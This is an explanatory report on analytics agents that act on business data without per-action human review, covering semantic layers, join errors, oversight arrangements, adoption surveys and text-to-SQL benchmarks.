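# Explaining and auditing analytics agents that act on business data without human review

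## What an analytics agent does and what it means to act without review

An analytics agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that queries a company's data, interprets the results and may then change something in another system, such as by pausing an advertising campaign, reordering stock or altering a discount. Software vendors call this "agentic analytics". Researchers more often write about "data agents", which *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the privacy risks, defines as language-model agents whose task is to query, combine, summarise and act on data. Companies have long let software act on figures by itself, but letting it infer why a figure changed and act on that conclusion is newer. In some cases, the software acts before anyone has seen the figure or the conclusion.

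An analytics agent at a hypothetical online retailer monitors revenue and conversion rate, the share of visits that end in an order. It is allowed to pause advertisements or change discounts.

### The data and the agent

The retailer's website, payment provider and advertising accounts each keep their own records. Software copies those records at regular intervals into a data warehouse, a database that exists for analysis rather than for taking orders. The warehouse holds tables, which resemble spreadsheets with fixed columns. A query is a written request for some of their contents, usually in the language SQL. This one returns the conversion rate on 3 November, separately for each source of visitors:

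```
SELECT source, 100.0 * SUM(orders) / SUM(visits) AS conversion_pct
FROM traffic
WHERE day = '2026-11-03'
GROUP BY source
```

Conversion rate is a metric, meaning a business quantity with an agreed formula. Source, device and region are dimensions, attributes by which an analyst can split the metric. The grain of a table is what one row stands for. In the traffic table above, one row stands for one hour of visits from one source on one type of device. The retailer also has an orders table with one row per order and a shipments table with one row per parcel, and joining the two is a common way to get a wrong total. If a £40 order goes out in two parcels, and a query joins the tables before adding up the order values, the £40 is counted twice. Engineers call this fan-out. The database raises no error, and the inflated total usually looks plausible.

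A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It cannot reach the warehouse by itself. An agent connects the model to tools, which are operations that ordinary software carries out on request. The model writes a request, such as the query above, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or hits a limit that the developers set. The retailer has given its agent three tools: run a query, pause a campaign, and set a discount.

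### One cycle, from figure to action

*What is Agentic Analytics?*, by the data-platform company Databricks, divides the agent's work into five repeating steps: ingest, analyse, explain, recommend and act. Microsoft's operations agents are another commercial product of this kind. At the retailer, one pass through the steps might go as follows.

On an ordinary Tuesday, the site has 20,000 visits and 600 orders by 11 a.m., a conversion rate of 3.0%. On Tuesday 3 November, it has 25,000 visits and 605 orders by the same time, a rate of 2.42%. The gap is well outside the usual variation, so the agent investigates. Its first query splits the rate by device. The rate is down by about the same amount on phones and computers, which makes a broken phone checkout unlikely. Its second query splits the rate by source. A campaign that began the evening before has brought 5,000 visits and 5 orders, while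 everything else has brought 20,000 visits and 600 orders, the usual 3.0%. The model concludes that the new campaign attracts people who do not buy. It calls the pause tool, and the advertising platform stops showing the ad. At 40p a click, the campaign had cost £2,000 that morning.

The retailer had five more orders than usual, and the rate fell only because visits grew. The conclusion might still be wrong, since people who clicked on Tuesday may come back and order on Friday.

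A dashboard, a fixed alert or a chatbot that answers data questions would have reported on the campaign without changing it. The dashboard would have displayed 2.42% and left the viewer to interpret it and decide what to do. The alert would have messaged the marketing manager when the rate dropped below, say, 2.5%, without explaining why. The chatbot uses text-to-SQL, in which a model writes a database query from a question in plain language. It would have produced the split by source only if the manager had asked for it.

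A conventional automated rule can also pause a campaign. "If conversion stays under 2.5% for two hours, pause the newest campaign" needs no language model and would have had the same effect here as the agent. But the manager can read the whole rule before switching it on. The agent decides afresh each time how to split the data, when to stop looking, and what counts as a cause. If the retailer authorises it to pause any campaign that is lowering conversion, the agent has to judge which campaigns are doing that.

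Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), two engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argue in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* that companies built their data systems for human analysts, who use context and scepticism to work around incomplete or wrong data. They warn that autonomous agents bring neither. This warning is probably too strong, since a model can run sanity checks if its instructions call for them. Still, much of what an analyst knows may not be in any table the agent can query, such as the fact that refunds reach the warehouse two days late.

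### What counts as acting without review

The industry's vocabulary doesn't clarify what it means for an agent to act without review. *Your Guide to Agentic Analytics*, published by the analytics vendor Tableau in July 2025, says that people will keep "human oversight" of the agents, but on the same page defines agentic AI as technology that lets agents act "without human oversight".

Researchers have built more careful scales of autonomy. *Data Agents* (2026) uses a scale from level 0, where people do everything by hand, to level 5, where the agent invents new methods. At level 3 the agent assembles and runs whole data pipelines under human supervision, and at level 4 it monitors the data and handles problems without supervision. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) uses a similar scale, modelled on the standard for levels of automated driving. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) looks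 instead at when the agent consults a person: at each step, only at the end, or never.

Most of these scales grade the agent as a whole, but a company that has to answer for pausing a particular campaign needs to classify individual actions. A very capable agent may investigate for an hour and then wait for a person's approval, while a crude one may pause campaigns all day without it. In this report, an agent acts without review when it carries out an action that no person has approved individually, even if a person approved the general rule behind it. The arrangements in use fall roughly into four types.

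| What the person does | At the retailer | Without review? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | The manager clicks "approve" on this pause, and only then does the ad stop | No |
| Approves a standing rule | In October the manager allowed pauses of any campaign costing under £5,000 a day | Yes |
| Can veto within a time limit | The agent posts a notice at 11:00 and pauses the campaign at 11:30 unless someone objects | Yes |
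| Reads a report afterwards | The manager sees a list of the week's pauses on Friday | Yes |

The veto row is debatable. Unlike the standing rule, a veto gives the manager a chance to look at this particular pause. But if she hasn't responded by 11:30, the record doesn't show whether she agreed or was in a meeting, so the pause counts as acting without review. If she opens the notice and approves it, the action moves to the first row. A company can also use several of these arrangements at once, such as a standing rule for pausing ads and individual approval for discounts, which cut into the margin on every sale.

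Now suppose the retailer grows and its manager approves 200 recommendations an hour. That gives her 18 seconds for each, which is enough to read the recommendation but not to rerun the queries, try a split that the agent left out, or ask the advertising team what they changed. If a proper check takes five minutes, an hour's recommendations need nearly 17 hours of work. Her screen may not help either because, as *Agents That Know Too Much* points out, more autonomous agents do more of the work out of the user's sight, whereas a simple interface issues one query that the user could read.

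Her approvals count as review under the definition, because each is a separate decision by a named person about a single action, made before it happens. If she ticks "select all", they do not count, because she has then made one decision about a batch. The definition is formal enough to include an 18-second click so that an outsider can apply it from the record without guessing how hard somebody was thinking. Whether the approval was any good is a separate question, and the evidence includes how long she took and how often she refused. A company in this position would be unwise to relax any safeguard that it would want for an agent with no approver.

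Survey evidence on the quality of checking is limited. For its *AI Adoption Research*, with fieldwork in early 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked 700 businesses that used AI how much human input or checking the outputs received. Of these, 67% answered "significant", 17% "some", 10% "a little" and 2% none. But in follow-up interviews, only a few businesses had a set procedure for checking, and the job usually fell to whoever had used the tool. Regulators have begun to doubt that human approval can keep up with agents. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and questioned relying on a human in the loop for every agent action.

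### How common it is

For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 105 firms detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. Among the firms, 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed approval for certain actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

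The share of firms whose agents act without review is not the 2% reported in the news. It could be as high as 46%, or a little more, if it includes firms whose agents execute actions within predefined rules, since those agents appear to work under a standing rule with nobody approving each action. However, the survey categories were not designed to measure review, and some of those firms may have a person confirm each step anyway. The stakes also seem modest so far, since no more than 9% of firms used agents for trades, payments or decisions about customers, or planned to within a year.

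Outside finance, official statistics mostly count firms that use AI of any kind. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share had risen to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on the same series. The share is much higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison averaged the six most recent surveys and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 66% of the firms using AI around the turn of the year used it solely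 to augment tasks.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses in Britain with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. Only a tenth of those users called their use extensive. Surveys of senior executives give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 69% across the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The ONS attributes such gaps partly to executives answering for the whole firm and partly to the size of the firms in each sample.

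The DSIT survey is the only one that covers agents across a whole economy, and it is now more than a year and a half old. In early 2025, 16% of UK businesses with at least five employees used AI, and 7% of those using AI used agentic AI, or about one in a hundred of all businesses that size. The share is very likely higher today. None of these surveys counts analytics agents separately.

### Four questions about one action

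When the retailer's agent pauses a campaign, someone may later ask whether the pause was acceptable. Answering that involves four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

The figure must be right, which means that 2.42% is the conversion rate as the business understands it, with test orders left out, for example, and nothing counted twice. Companies increasingly write such definitions down in a semantic layer, a machine-readable set of them that sits between the data and whoever queries it. The diagnosis must also be right. The campaign has to be the reason the rate fell, and an exact figure does not guarantee that. The action must have been permitted, so someone with the authority must have allowed this agent to pause this kind of campaign, at this cost, on that date. Finally, a person who was not there must be able to reconstruct what data the agent used, what it ran, what came back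 and what it then did.

Suppose the agent did nothing wrong on the morning of 3 November. The 2.42% figure was exact, the campaign's visitors never came back to buy, and the October rule allowed the pause. The agent's log contains one line: "Paused campaign, low conversion." In late December the advertising agency disputes the pause and asks to see the numbers. The warehouse keeps hourly traffic for thirty days, so the rows behind the figure no longer exist, and nobody saved the query results. The retailer has only the log line to show the agency.

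## What a semantic layer is and how it turns a question into a query

When the advertising agency disputes the November pause, it may well ask what the retailer counts as an order. The traffic table doesn't contain that definition. It depends on earlier decisions, possibly made by different people at the company, to exclude test orders and to treat cancellations in a particular way. The retailer would record these decisions in the semantic layer and keep them up to date.

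### What the definitions contain

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) lists what a semantic layer usually contains. Rumiantsau and Fokeev both work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software. Most of the list is knowledge a senior analyst already has, such as which of two similar tables to use for online sales, how to compute gross margin, which joins are safe, and whether "region" means the customer's or the store's. The list also covers oddities in the data. In the paper's sample retail dataset, for example, promotion number 1 means "no discount". The stock table in that dataset holds a new count for every day, so a query that adds up the days gives a figure about a thousand times too high.

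Here is how the retailer might write down net revenue:

```
metric:      net_revenue
meaning:     value of orders less refunds, in pounds
table:       orders          (grain: one row per order)
formula:     SUM(order_value - refunded_value)
filters:     status <> 'cancelled' AND is_test = FALSE
date:        ordered_on
dimensions:  source, device, region
joins:       customers, on customer_id (many orders, one customer)
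synonyms:    revenue, sales
owner:       head of finance
version:     4, in force from 1 October 2026
```

The filters apply to every query for this metric, even if the person asking forgets them. The synonyms line defines what "sales" means when a manager uses the word loosely.

The date line reflects a choice about which day a refund counts against. Suppose a customer buys a £100 coat on 3 November and returns it on the 20th. Under this definition the refund comes off 3 November, so a query for that day gives a lower figure in December than it gave at the time. The retailer could instead date refunds by the day it pays them, which would leave the 3 November figure unchanged and take £100 off the figure for the 20th. Accountants and marketers may reasonably want different rules, and the semantic layer only stores the one the head of finance picks.

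### From question to query

Semantic layers come in two forms. In one, which Rumiantsau and Fokeev call the runtime form, software uses the definitions to build the query while the system runs. MetricFlow, the query engine from the data-tools company dbt Labs, works this way.

Suppose the marketing manager asks on 3 November, "What was revenue by region last week?" The model has a list of the available metrics and dimensions with their descriptions. It doesn't write SQL. It picks from the list and returns a short request:

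```
metric:    net_revenue
group by:  region
dates:     2026-10-26 to 2026-11-01
```

Ordinary software, the compiler, takes over from there. It looks up the formula and the table. It finds that region is a column of the customers table, checks that the definitions allow a join from orders to customers, and adds the filters. Then it writes the query and sends it to the warehouse:

```
SELECT customers.region,
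       SUM(orders.order_value - orders.refunded_value) AS net_revenue
FROM orders
LEFT JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE orders.status <> 'cancelled'
  AND orders.is_test = FALSE
  AND orders.ordered_on BETWEEN '2026-10-26' AND '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY customers.region
```

The same request, under the same version of the definitions, produces the same query every time. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), two dbt Labs employees, claim in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* that if the model picks the right metric and dimensions, the query "is guaranteed to be correct". If the model wrongly picks gross revenue, or reads "last week" as the last seven days when the user meant something else, the query will correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked. The query is also correct only relative to the definition. If the head of finance failed to account for gift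 cards when defining revenue, every query that uses the definition will contain the same error.

This consistency comes with narrower coverage, since the compiler can only answer questions that somebody has modelled. MetricFlow also limits how many joins a query can chain together. In an example from dbt Labs' *Joins*, orders link to customers, customers to countries and countries to sales regions, and a user can split orders by country but not by region. Three of Ganz and Perigaud's eleven test questions needed too many joins, and the semantic layer could answer none of them until a language model had written three extra tables that did some of the joining in advance.

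When the definitions don't cover a question, the compiler returns an error. Ganz and Perigaud recommend falling back to text-to-SQL for exploratory questions, which is sensible when an analyst is reading the answer. An agent that can pause campaigns shouldn't switch silently, because it may base its next action on a formula it has just improvised.

In the other form, the semantic layer is a document of definitions that the model reads in its prompt before writing the SQL itself. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested one, a text file of about 9,000 characters written by an analyst who knew the dataset. Such a file takes an afternoon to start and can include guidance that doesn't fit into a formula, such as "refunds arrive two days late, so don't trust Monday's figure before Wednesday". It helps models a lot, but nothing ensures that a model applies it.

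A company that buys a semantic-layer product still has to look at the queries that reach its warehouse to know which form its agent uses. Snowflake's *Why Do We Need Semantic Views?* (2026), by an engineer at the data-warehouse company, describes how the same definitions support both. A query sent directly to a semantic view gives a deterministic result, but agents may also use the view as guidance for SQL they write.

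### Why joins need rules

The difference between the two forms shows most clearly in fan-out. Suppose the retailer has two orders. Order A is worth £100 and went out in three shipments. Order B is worth £50 and went out in one. Revenue is £150. Now someone joins orders to shipments, perhaps to look at delivery times, and gets this:

| Order | Order value | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 1 |
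| A | £100 | 2 |
| A | £100 | 3 |
| B | £50 | 4 |

Adding up the second column gives £350. The average order value is wrong too, at £87.50 instead of £75. A tempting repair is to add up only the distinct values, which gives £150 here, but by luck: with a third order, also worth £50, the total would still come out at £150 when it should be £200. The sound repair is to shrink the shipments table to one row per order before joining, so that the join has nothing to repeat:

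```
SELECT SUM(o.order_value) AS revenue,
       SUM(s.shipments)   AS shipments
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN (SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS shipments
           FROM shipments
           GROUP BY order_id) s
  ON o.order_id = s.order_id
```

This returns £150 and four shipments.

A document can include warnings about all this, and a good model will usually follow them. A compiler works from keys, which are columns that link tables. `order_id` is a primary key in the orders table, where each value appears once, and a foreign key in shipments, where values can repeat. MetricFlow allows a join from a foreign key to a primary key, as from orders to customers, because each order has only one customer. It blocks a join from a primary key to a foreign key, the kind that turned £150 into £350.

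So a request for net revenue by delivery company fails. The question has no answer until someone decides how to assign an order's revenue to delivery companies. If one company carried two of order A's shipments and another carried the third, the retailer could divide the £100 by shipment, divide it by the value of the contents, or count all of it under both companies. The error stops the query before an agent makes that choice for the retailer.

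The protection depends on an engineer labelling the keys correctly. If she wrongly marks `order_id` in shipments as unique, the compiler permits the join and the £350 reappears. Coginiti's *Semantic Layer Audit* (2026), a checklist from another vendor, therefore recommends testing that a table meant to have one row per order does.

Capable models still sometimes make this mistake. Snowflake's March 2026 article shows a query that a model wrote to count customers in states with sales above $500 million. The query joined each customer to both catalogue purchases and web purchases before adding anything up. A customer with three catalogue purchases and four web purchases would take up twelve rows, with each catalogue purchase counted four times and each web purchase three times. The query used the inflated totals only to select the states and then listed states and numbers of customers, so a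 reader would have seen no suspicious sales figure. This is one example from a company that sells the remedy, so it is weak evidence of how often the mistake happens.

Averaging ratios causes a related error. On 3 November, the retailer's new campaign converted 0.1% of its visits, and all other traffic converted 3.0%. The average of those two rates is 1.55%, but the true rate was 2.42% because the campaign brought only a fifth of the visits. If the semantic layer defines conversion as total orders divided by total visits, the compiler recomputes both totals for each split and never averages the rates.

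### What a semantic layer is not

Companies keep several other descriptions of their data, and vendors don't always distinguish them from a semantic layer. In practice, these descriptions differ in which decisions they leave to the retailer's agent.

| Description | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Database schema | Tables, columns and data types | Whether revenue subtracts the column `refunded_value` |
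| Data catalogue | A searchable inventory of tables, with descriptions and contacts | The exact formula, in a form that software can run |
| Semantic layer | Metrics, dimensions, joins and filters | Whether the agent may pause a campaign |
| Ontology with actions | Business objects, the links between them and the changes that users may make to them | Whether pausing this campaign is a good idea |
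| Retrieved documents | Passages from wikis, messages and reports that a search finds relevant | Whether the passage is current, and whether another contradicts it |

Palantir's *Core concepts*, part of the documentation for its Foundry software, explains the parts of an ontology by comparing an object type to a dataset, an object to a row and a link to a join. An ontology also has action types, which the comparison doesn't cover. An action type defines a set of changes that a user can make at once, along with their side effects, and roles control who has access to it. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* describes the data as the nouns of the business and the actions as its verbs. The retailer could have an object type called Campaign, with an action type called Pause that takes a campaign and a reason.

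Microsoft's Fabric data platform includes both semantic models, which hold measures and dimensions, and ontologies, which add business rules and actions. A customer can generate an ontology from a semantic model it already uses, which keeps the names consistent. Fabric IQ, the part of the platform that combines them, became generally available in September. However, LeMagIT's *Ontologies et agents IA* (2026) reports that one customer, the electrical distributor Sonepar, warns that building the ontologies remains an organisational challenge. That seems right, since the hard part is getting departments to agree on what counts as a customer.

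### A looser approach: OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a different approach, an internal tool that answers employees' questions about 70,000 datasets. Modelling every metric across that many tables would be a very large job, and nobody could have anticipated many of the questions. So the agent writes its own SQL, using what OpenAI calls six layers of context.

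| Layer | What it adds | Who or what keeps it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, how tables derive from one another, and past queries that show which tables people join | A daily job refreshes it, along with any mistakes in the past queries |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and columns, including known caveats | The experts, by hand |
| Codex enrichment | A table's purpose, grain, keys and freshness, worked out from the code that builds it | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which rereads the code daily |
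| Institutional knowledge | Launches, outages, code names and official metric definitions, from Slack, Google Docs and Notion | Whoever wrote the document |
| Memory | Corrections and unusual filters from earlier conversations | Users, who confirm and edit the entries |
| Runtime context | A live look at a table that is new or whose description is out of date | The agent, which queries the warehouse on the spot |

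A daily pipeline merges the first three layers into one description per table. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning. When a question comes in, the agent retrieves only the descriptions that seem most relevant.

The third layer exists largely because the second is hard to keep current. Xu, in *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a conference talk, said that table descriptions "get easily outdated" and that updating them by hand across 70,000 tables is incredibly tedious. The code that builds a table is harder to neglect. It can show, for instance, that a table contains only traffic from OpenAI's own apps, which can't be inferred from the column names.

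The fourth layer holds information that no semantic layer would. When a user asked why the use of connectors had dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025. The system had stopped recording some usage, so the data showed a decline that hadn't happened. An agent with perfect metric definitions but no access to the messages in this layer could have computed that decline correctly, reported it and acted on it.

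But that layer also holds official metric definitions, and a definition in a document helps only if the search finds it. Other definitions end up in the agent's memory. Xu showed a correction to a query for daily active users: count people who sent at least one message, leave out external users, and use Pacific time. This correction is effectively a metric definition. It would have an owner and a version number in a semantic layer, but in the agent's memory it has a scope (one user, one team's channel or the whole company) and may conflict with other memories in the same scope. Xu acknowledged that bad memories exist. An offline job is meant to prune them, and in the meantime the model can disregard an entry that looks wrong. She thought the agent usually ends up in the right place "if at least 80% of the signals are good".

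This is a reasonable approach for a tool that answers an analyst. The agent lists its assumptions and links to the raw results, and OpenAI regularly tests it against hand-written queries for important metrics. When a request is vague, the agent asks for clarification, and if nobody replies it picks a default, such as the last seven or thirty days. The retailer's agent acts without an analyst reading its answers. The conversion rate it calculates could shift because a search returned a different document that morning, and the agent would pause a campaign as a result. Only a handful of metrics can trigger an action, so the retailer can compile those strictly and use the looser sources to work out why a figure moved.

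### Owners and versions

A change in a metric's definition can look like a change in the business. Suppose that on 10 November the head of finance publishes version 5 of the net revenue definition, which excludes delivery charges. If those made up 6% of the total, net revenue drops 6% overnight even though customers buy the same things as before. According to Coginiti's checklist, a person who sees revenue jump 15% overnight asks questions, whereas an agent repeats the number. The retailer's agent might even cut prices in response to the apparent drop. To prevent this, it should compare days only under the same version of the definition, which means recomputing past net revenue under version 5 before looking for a trend.

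The retailer also needs to keep old versions of its definitions. When the agency asks in December about a figure from 3 November, the retailer has to apply the definition that was in force that day. Ganz and Perigaud stored their definitions in Git, which records every change to a set of text files, who made it and when. After they added their new tables, the semantic layer updated itself as soon as the change reached Git, so any review has to happen before then.

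Software can do part of the reviewing. When someone creates a semantic view, Snowflake checks that each metric aggregates rows, that each relationship runs from many rows to one, and that no two definitions depend on each other. It would still accept a net revenue metric that ignored refunds, because the formula is valid. Only a person who knows the business can spot that mistake, and doing so is the owner's job. The owner also needs to know about changes to the underlying data. If an engineer alters the code that fills `refunded_value`, version 4 will give a different result even though its text is the same.

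### Moving definitions between tools

The retailer's warehouse, dashboards and agent may come from three vendors, each with its own format for definitions. Changing the definition of net revenue then takes three edits, and if somebody forgets one, the dashboard and the agent report different figures. A shared exchange format would let the retailer write the definition once and convert it for each tool.

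The main attempt at a shared format for semantic layers is Apache Ossie, which began as the Open Semantic Interchange. Its founders included Snowflake, and by the project's own count it has grown from 17 launch partners to more than 50 organisations. In June 2026 it entered the Apache Incubator, where the Apache Software Foundation prepares new open-source projects. It was renamed to avoid confusion with other projects called OSI, but its specification stayed the same. An Apache Ossie file lists datasets, fields, relationships and metrics, with the formula for each metric in one or more dialects of SQL. It can also include plain-language instructions for AI systems, so a compiler and a language model can use the same file.

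The project is still young. In the summer, its status page at the Apache Software Foundation, *Apache Ossie (Incubating)* (2026), listed no release, and Honeydew, a founding partner, warns that field names and mappings may still change. Microsoft affirmed its commitment to the project on 29 September in *Microsoft & Snowflake’s Commitment to Apache Ossie*, by an employee who posts as wadecb (2026). The announcement describes Ossie as still in incubation and presents a converter that turns one Ossie file into both a Snowflake semantic view and a model for Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software.

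Apache's stated aim is for tools to exchange definitions "without loss of meaning", but current tools fall short of that. Prologika, a consultancy that works with Microsoft's products, says in *Open Semantic Interchange (OSI) Reloaded* (2026) that only tables and relationships carry over from Microsoft's much richer models. According to dbt Labs' *Apache Ossie semantic layer documents*, dbt accepts only versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 of the format. If a file contains a type of metric that dbt doesn't support, dbt drops the metric, logs a warning and continues.

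A person who finds net revenue missing from a dashboard will complain, but an agent that can't find it may write its own formula from the orders table. After each conversion, the retailer should check that no metric is missing and that both systems return the same figure for the same day. The figures can differ because the project does not yet have a standard way to query the definitions, so two tools can build different queries from the same file.

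## How much written business definitions improve an agent's answers

Keeping a semantic layer up to date takes the retailer steady work, and the most direct benefit is an agent that gets more answers right. Researchers and vendors measure this by giving a model the same questions with and without the definitions and checking its answers against known results. Definitions help in nearly every such test from 2026, but the gain ranges from zero to more than 60 percentage points, depending mainly on how many of the questions require facts that the database doesn't contain.

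### The dbt Labs benchmark

Ganz and Perigaud compared text-to-SQL with dbt's semantic layer on 11 questions about claims, policies and premiums at an invented insurer with 15 tables. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, the questions come from a longer set by the company data.world. Each model answered every question 20 times with each method, so each score is based on 220 answers. For text-to-SQL, the model had the entire schema in its prompt, which Ganz and Perigaud concede isn't practical for a large database.

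| Model and tables | Text-to-SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023, original tables | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three tables added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, three tables added | 84.1% | 100.0% |

The 72.7% is eight questions out of 11. With the layer, both models answered those eight correctly in every run. They failed every run on the other three, which the layer couldn't express because they exceeded MetricFlow's limit on joins. Text-to-SQL did much worse on the eight, at 62.5% for Sonnet and 51.2% for GPT-5.3 Codex, but it did better than the layer on the other three, which GPT-5.3 Codex got right in all 60 runs.

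dbt Labs' *Repeated runs on selected models* argues that counting the three questions drags down the layer's score unfairly. Leaving them out would be unfair too, because a user doesn't know in advance which questions the layer covers. The real trouble is that an accuracy score treats "I can't answer that" and a wrong number as the same failure. For the retailer's agent they are very different, since an error message stops the investigation and a wrong conversion rate may pause a campaign. On the original tables, the semantic layer failed in 60 of 220 runs and text-to-SQL in 78. Ganz and Perigaud describe the typical text-to-SQL failure as a plausible but incorrect answer, so the eight-point gap probably understates the layer's advantage for an agent that acts. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) deals with this by building a test in which about half the tasks have no correct query,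 and the right response is to refuse, abstain or ask for clarification.

On this benchmark, the three added tables helped Sonnet more than the semantic layer did. The tables raised its text-to-SQL score by 25.5 points, and switching from text-to-SQL to the semantic layer on the improved tables added another 8.2. Ganz and Perigaud asked for the fewest tables that would make all 11 questions answerable, so the scores of 98% and 100% show what a semantic layer can reach when someone has seen the questions beforehand.

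Ganz and Perigaud's results don't establish their further claim that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data". Sonnet scored 98.2%, failing four of 220 runs, and Ganz and Perigaud don't report whether those runs ended in an error message or a wrong number. In a separate comparison of models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% on questions that the layer does cover, roughly the score it would get if one question in eight failed every time. If the definitions were sound, the compiler can't have got a join wrong in those runs, but the model may have requested the wrong metric or date range, which raises no error.

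A compiler can also introduce errors. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that uses a different company's semantic layer. In one case, the model's request included a filter on US states, but the engine found no join path to the states table and silently dropped the filter. MetricFlow may well reject such a request. Still, it is safer to say that a compiler rules out some silent errors, such as a formula that changes from run to run, and leaves others possible.

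### The Cube study

Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the other kind of semantic layer, a document in the prompt. They gave three models 100 questions about a sample retail database. Each model answered every question once with the schema alone and once with the schema and the document. The models had no tools and could not see the result and try again. They excluded one question because its reference query exceeded the memory limit.

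| Model | Schema only | With document | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

This is a paired design: the same questions appear in both conditions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Only the questions whose result changed are evidence of the document's effect. For Sonnet, 38 results changed, 30 for the better and 8 for the worse. If the document made no difference, the changes should divide about evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The result holds for all three models, and the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance in either condition. On these questions, writing the document helped far more than switching to another leading model.

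The right-to-wrong column is harder to interpret because each model had only one attempt per condition. The document may have misled the models on a few questions, but some of the changes in both columns are probably random variation between runs. When Khoeurn and colleagues ran an identical agent twice on their own tasks, about a fifth of the outcomes changed.

Many of the gains came from facts that are obvious to anyone who works with the data. For example, the sales records end in December 2009, so a model that counted "last quarter" back from today's date got an empty result. The document specified which date to count from.

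With the document, nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Many of the failed questions called for percentiles, correlations or rankings with thresholds, which the document didn't define. Others needed long queries in which a small slip changed the result, and a few were ambiguous enough that the model's interpretation differed from the question writer's. Rumiantsau and Fokeev believe that a longer document would fix all of these. They didn't test that, and it seems doubtful for the long queries, where the model may have every definition and still combine them incorrectly.

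Several things besides Cube's commercial interest call for caution. The document's author hadn't seen the questions "in their final form", so the author may have seen drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, although it applied the same standard to both conditions. The paper also gives the document's size as 4 KB, about half its real size.

The paper's limitations section mentions an internal experiment in which an agent with tools and equivalent knowledge did no better than a model with only the schema. The paper gives no details, so this could reflect a badly built agent. The result still matters because the retailer's agent also uses tools, while the main reported gain comes from a setup without tools.

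### Do better models make definitions unnecessary?

Between 2023 and 2026, text-to-SQL doubled its score on dbt's original tables without written definitions. axiussdc reports in *The 7-Table Fallacy*, a data-modelling vendor's newsletter, that Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck scored 94–95% on BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, using only the schema. Matson concluded that good data modelling already is the semantic layer. If the trend continues, the retailer might reasonably wait for a better model and name its columns clearly in the meantime.

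Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental support for this objection in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*. They start from computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which use more computation eventually beat systems with human expertise built in. They ran three generations of OpenAI models in Codex, a general coding agent, and compared it with agents built for data questions. With o3, from early 2025, the purpose-built agent was more accurate on one of two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, Codex was well ahead on both, and on the harder one it took about a quarter as many steps as with o3. One purpose-built rival was a partial reconstruction because its developers haven't published all the code, but the trend across generations is clear enough. A company that built an elaborate pipeline in 2025 to make up for a weak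 model may no longer need it.

More than 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors came from misreading what the task meant, using the wrong table or metric, or matching the wrong entities and identifiers. Because the total number of errors has been shrinking, this share doesn't mean that newer models understand business terms less well. Although GPT-5.6 Sol categorized the failures itself, the pattern makes sense, because a model can learn from its training how to write a join, but not that the retailer's head of finance deducts a refund on the day of the original order.

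*TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026) tested this distinction directly. Its 42 tasks come from projects that move companies to new business software, and each is labeled by where its answer can be found. Five models attempted the tasks with and without 25 passages retrieved from the company's collected notes.

| Where the answer can be found | Tasks | Gain from the company's notes |
|---|---|---|
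| Only in the company's own systems | 14 | 64.3 points |
| In public documentation | 17 | 18.1 points |
| In the task itself | 11 | 0.5 points |

The last row rules out the possibility that the graders simply liked longer answers. The notes also narrowed the gap between the best and worst model from 22 points to 8. The test is small and covers one company, and the same vendor built both the test and the system being tested. But the ordering is what one would expect if the models lacked private facts rather than reasoning ability.

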